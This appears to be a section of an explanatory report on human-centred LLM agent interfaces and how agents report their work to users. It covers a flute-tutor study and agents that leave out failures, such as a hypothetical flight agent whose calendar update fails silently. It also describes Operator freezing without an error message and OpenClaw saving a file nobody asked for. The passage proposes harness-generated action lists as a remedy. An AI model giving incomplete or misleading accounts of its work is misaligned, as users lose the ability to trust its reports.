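An agent that answers questions well still helps only the users who ask them. Chin, Wang and Xia (2024), in *Human-Centered LLM-Agent User Interface*, argue that an agent should find out what the user needs and suggest ways of using the system that the user wouldn't have thought of. Their example is a flute tutor that controls a screen, a sound system and gloves that move the player's fingers. It can suggest a slower tempo or a different kind of guidance to a beginner who knows nothing about the settings. The evidence is three video demonstrations, in two of which a developer played a user who didn't know the system. The demonstrations therefore show that an agent can make such suggestions, but not whether real beginners would benefit.

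### When the agent reports on its work

An agent's closing message is often the only part of its work that the user reads, so an omission can mislead them as much as a false statement.

Suppose the flight agent also has a calendar tool, and the user asks it to move the flight and update the calendar. The agent changes the booking, but the calendar call fails because a password has expired. If the agent writes only "Your flight is now on Friday at 09:15", the message is true, but the user may believe that the calendar is up to date and conclude that they can rely on the agent to update it next time.

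Users can also come to believe that the system can do less than it can. If the agent writes "I can't update calendars", the user may never ask again, even though the tool would work with a new password. The agent would do better to say whether it has no tool for the action, lacks permission, or tried and failed, so that the user knows whether to do the job by hand, grant access or ask again later.

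When an agent doesn't report an error, some people invent their own explanations. In the study by Shome and colleagues, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked automated visitors. Operator generally froze without an error message. Many users didn't notice anything had gone wrong, and others blamed their computer's security settings or themselves.

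An agent may also not tell the user everything it did. When OpenClaw planned a schedule for the students, it also saved the schedule as a file, and eight of the 20 wrote that this surprised them. The file was harmless, but a student who hadn't known that the agent could write to their folders found out only by finding the file.

Some omissions may come from how agents handle long tasks. When a session no longer fits in the context window, the harness typically replaces the earlier part with a summary. According to OpenAI, each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed, and the model then can't report them, however honest it is. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can preserve such details by keeping notes across context windows.

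The harness ran the calls, so its record of the results is more reliable than the model's memory. It could add a short list taken directly from that record to the closing message, such as "booking changed, calendar update failed". The students would also have learned about the saved file from such a list. The list can't include work the agent never attempted, so if the agent never tries to update the calendar, the user can find out only by comparing the list with the original request.
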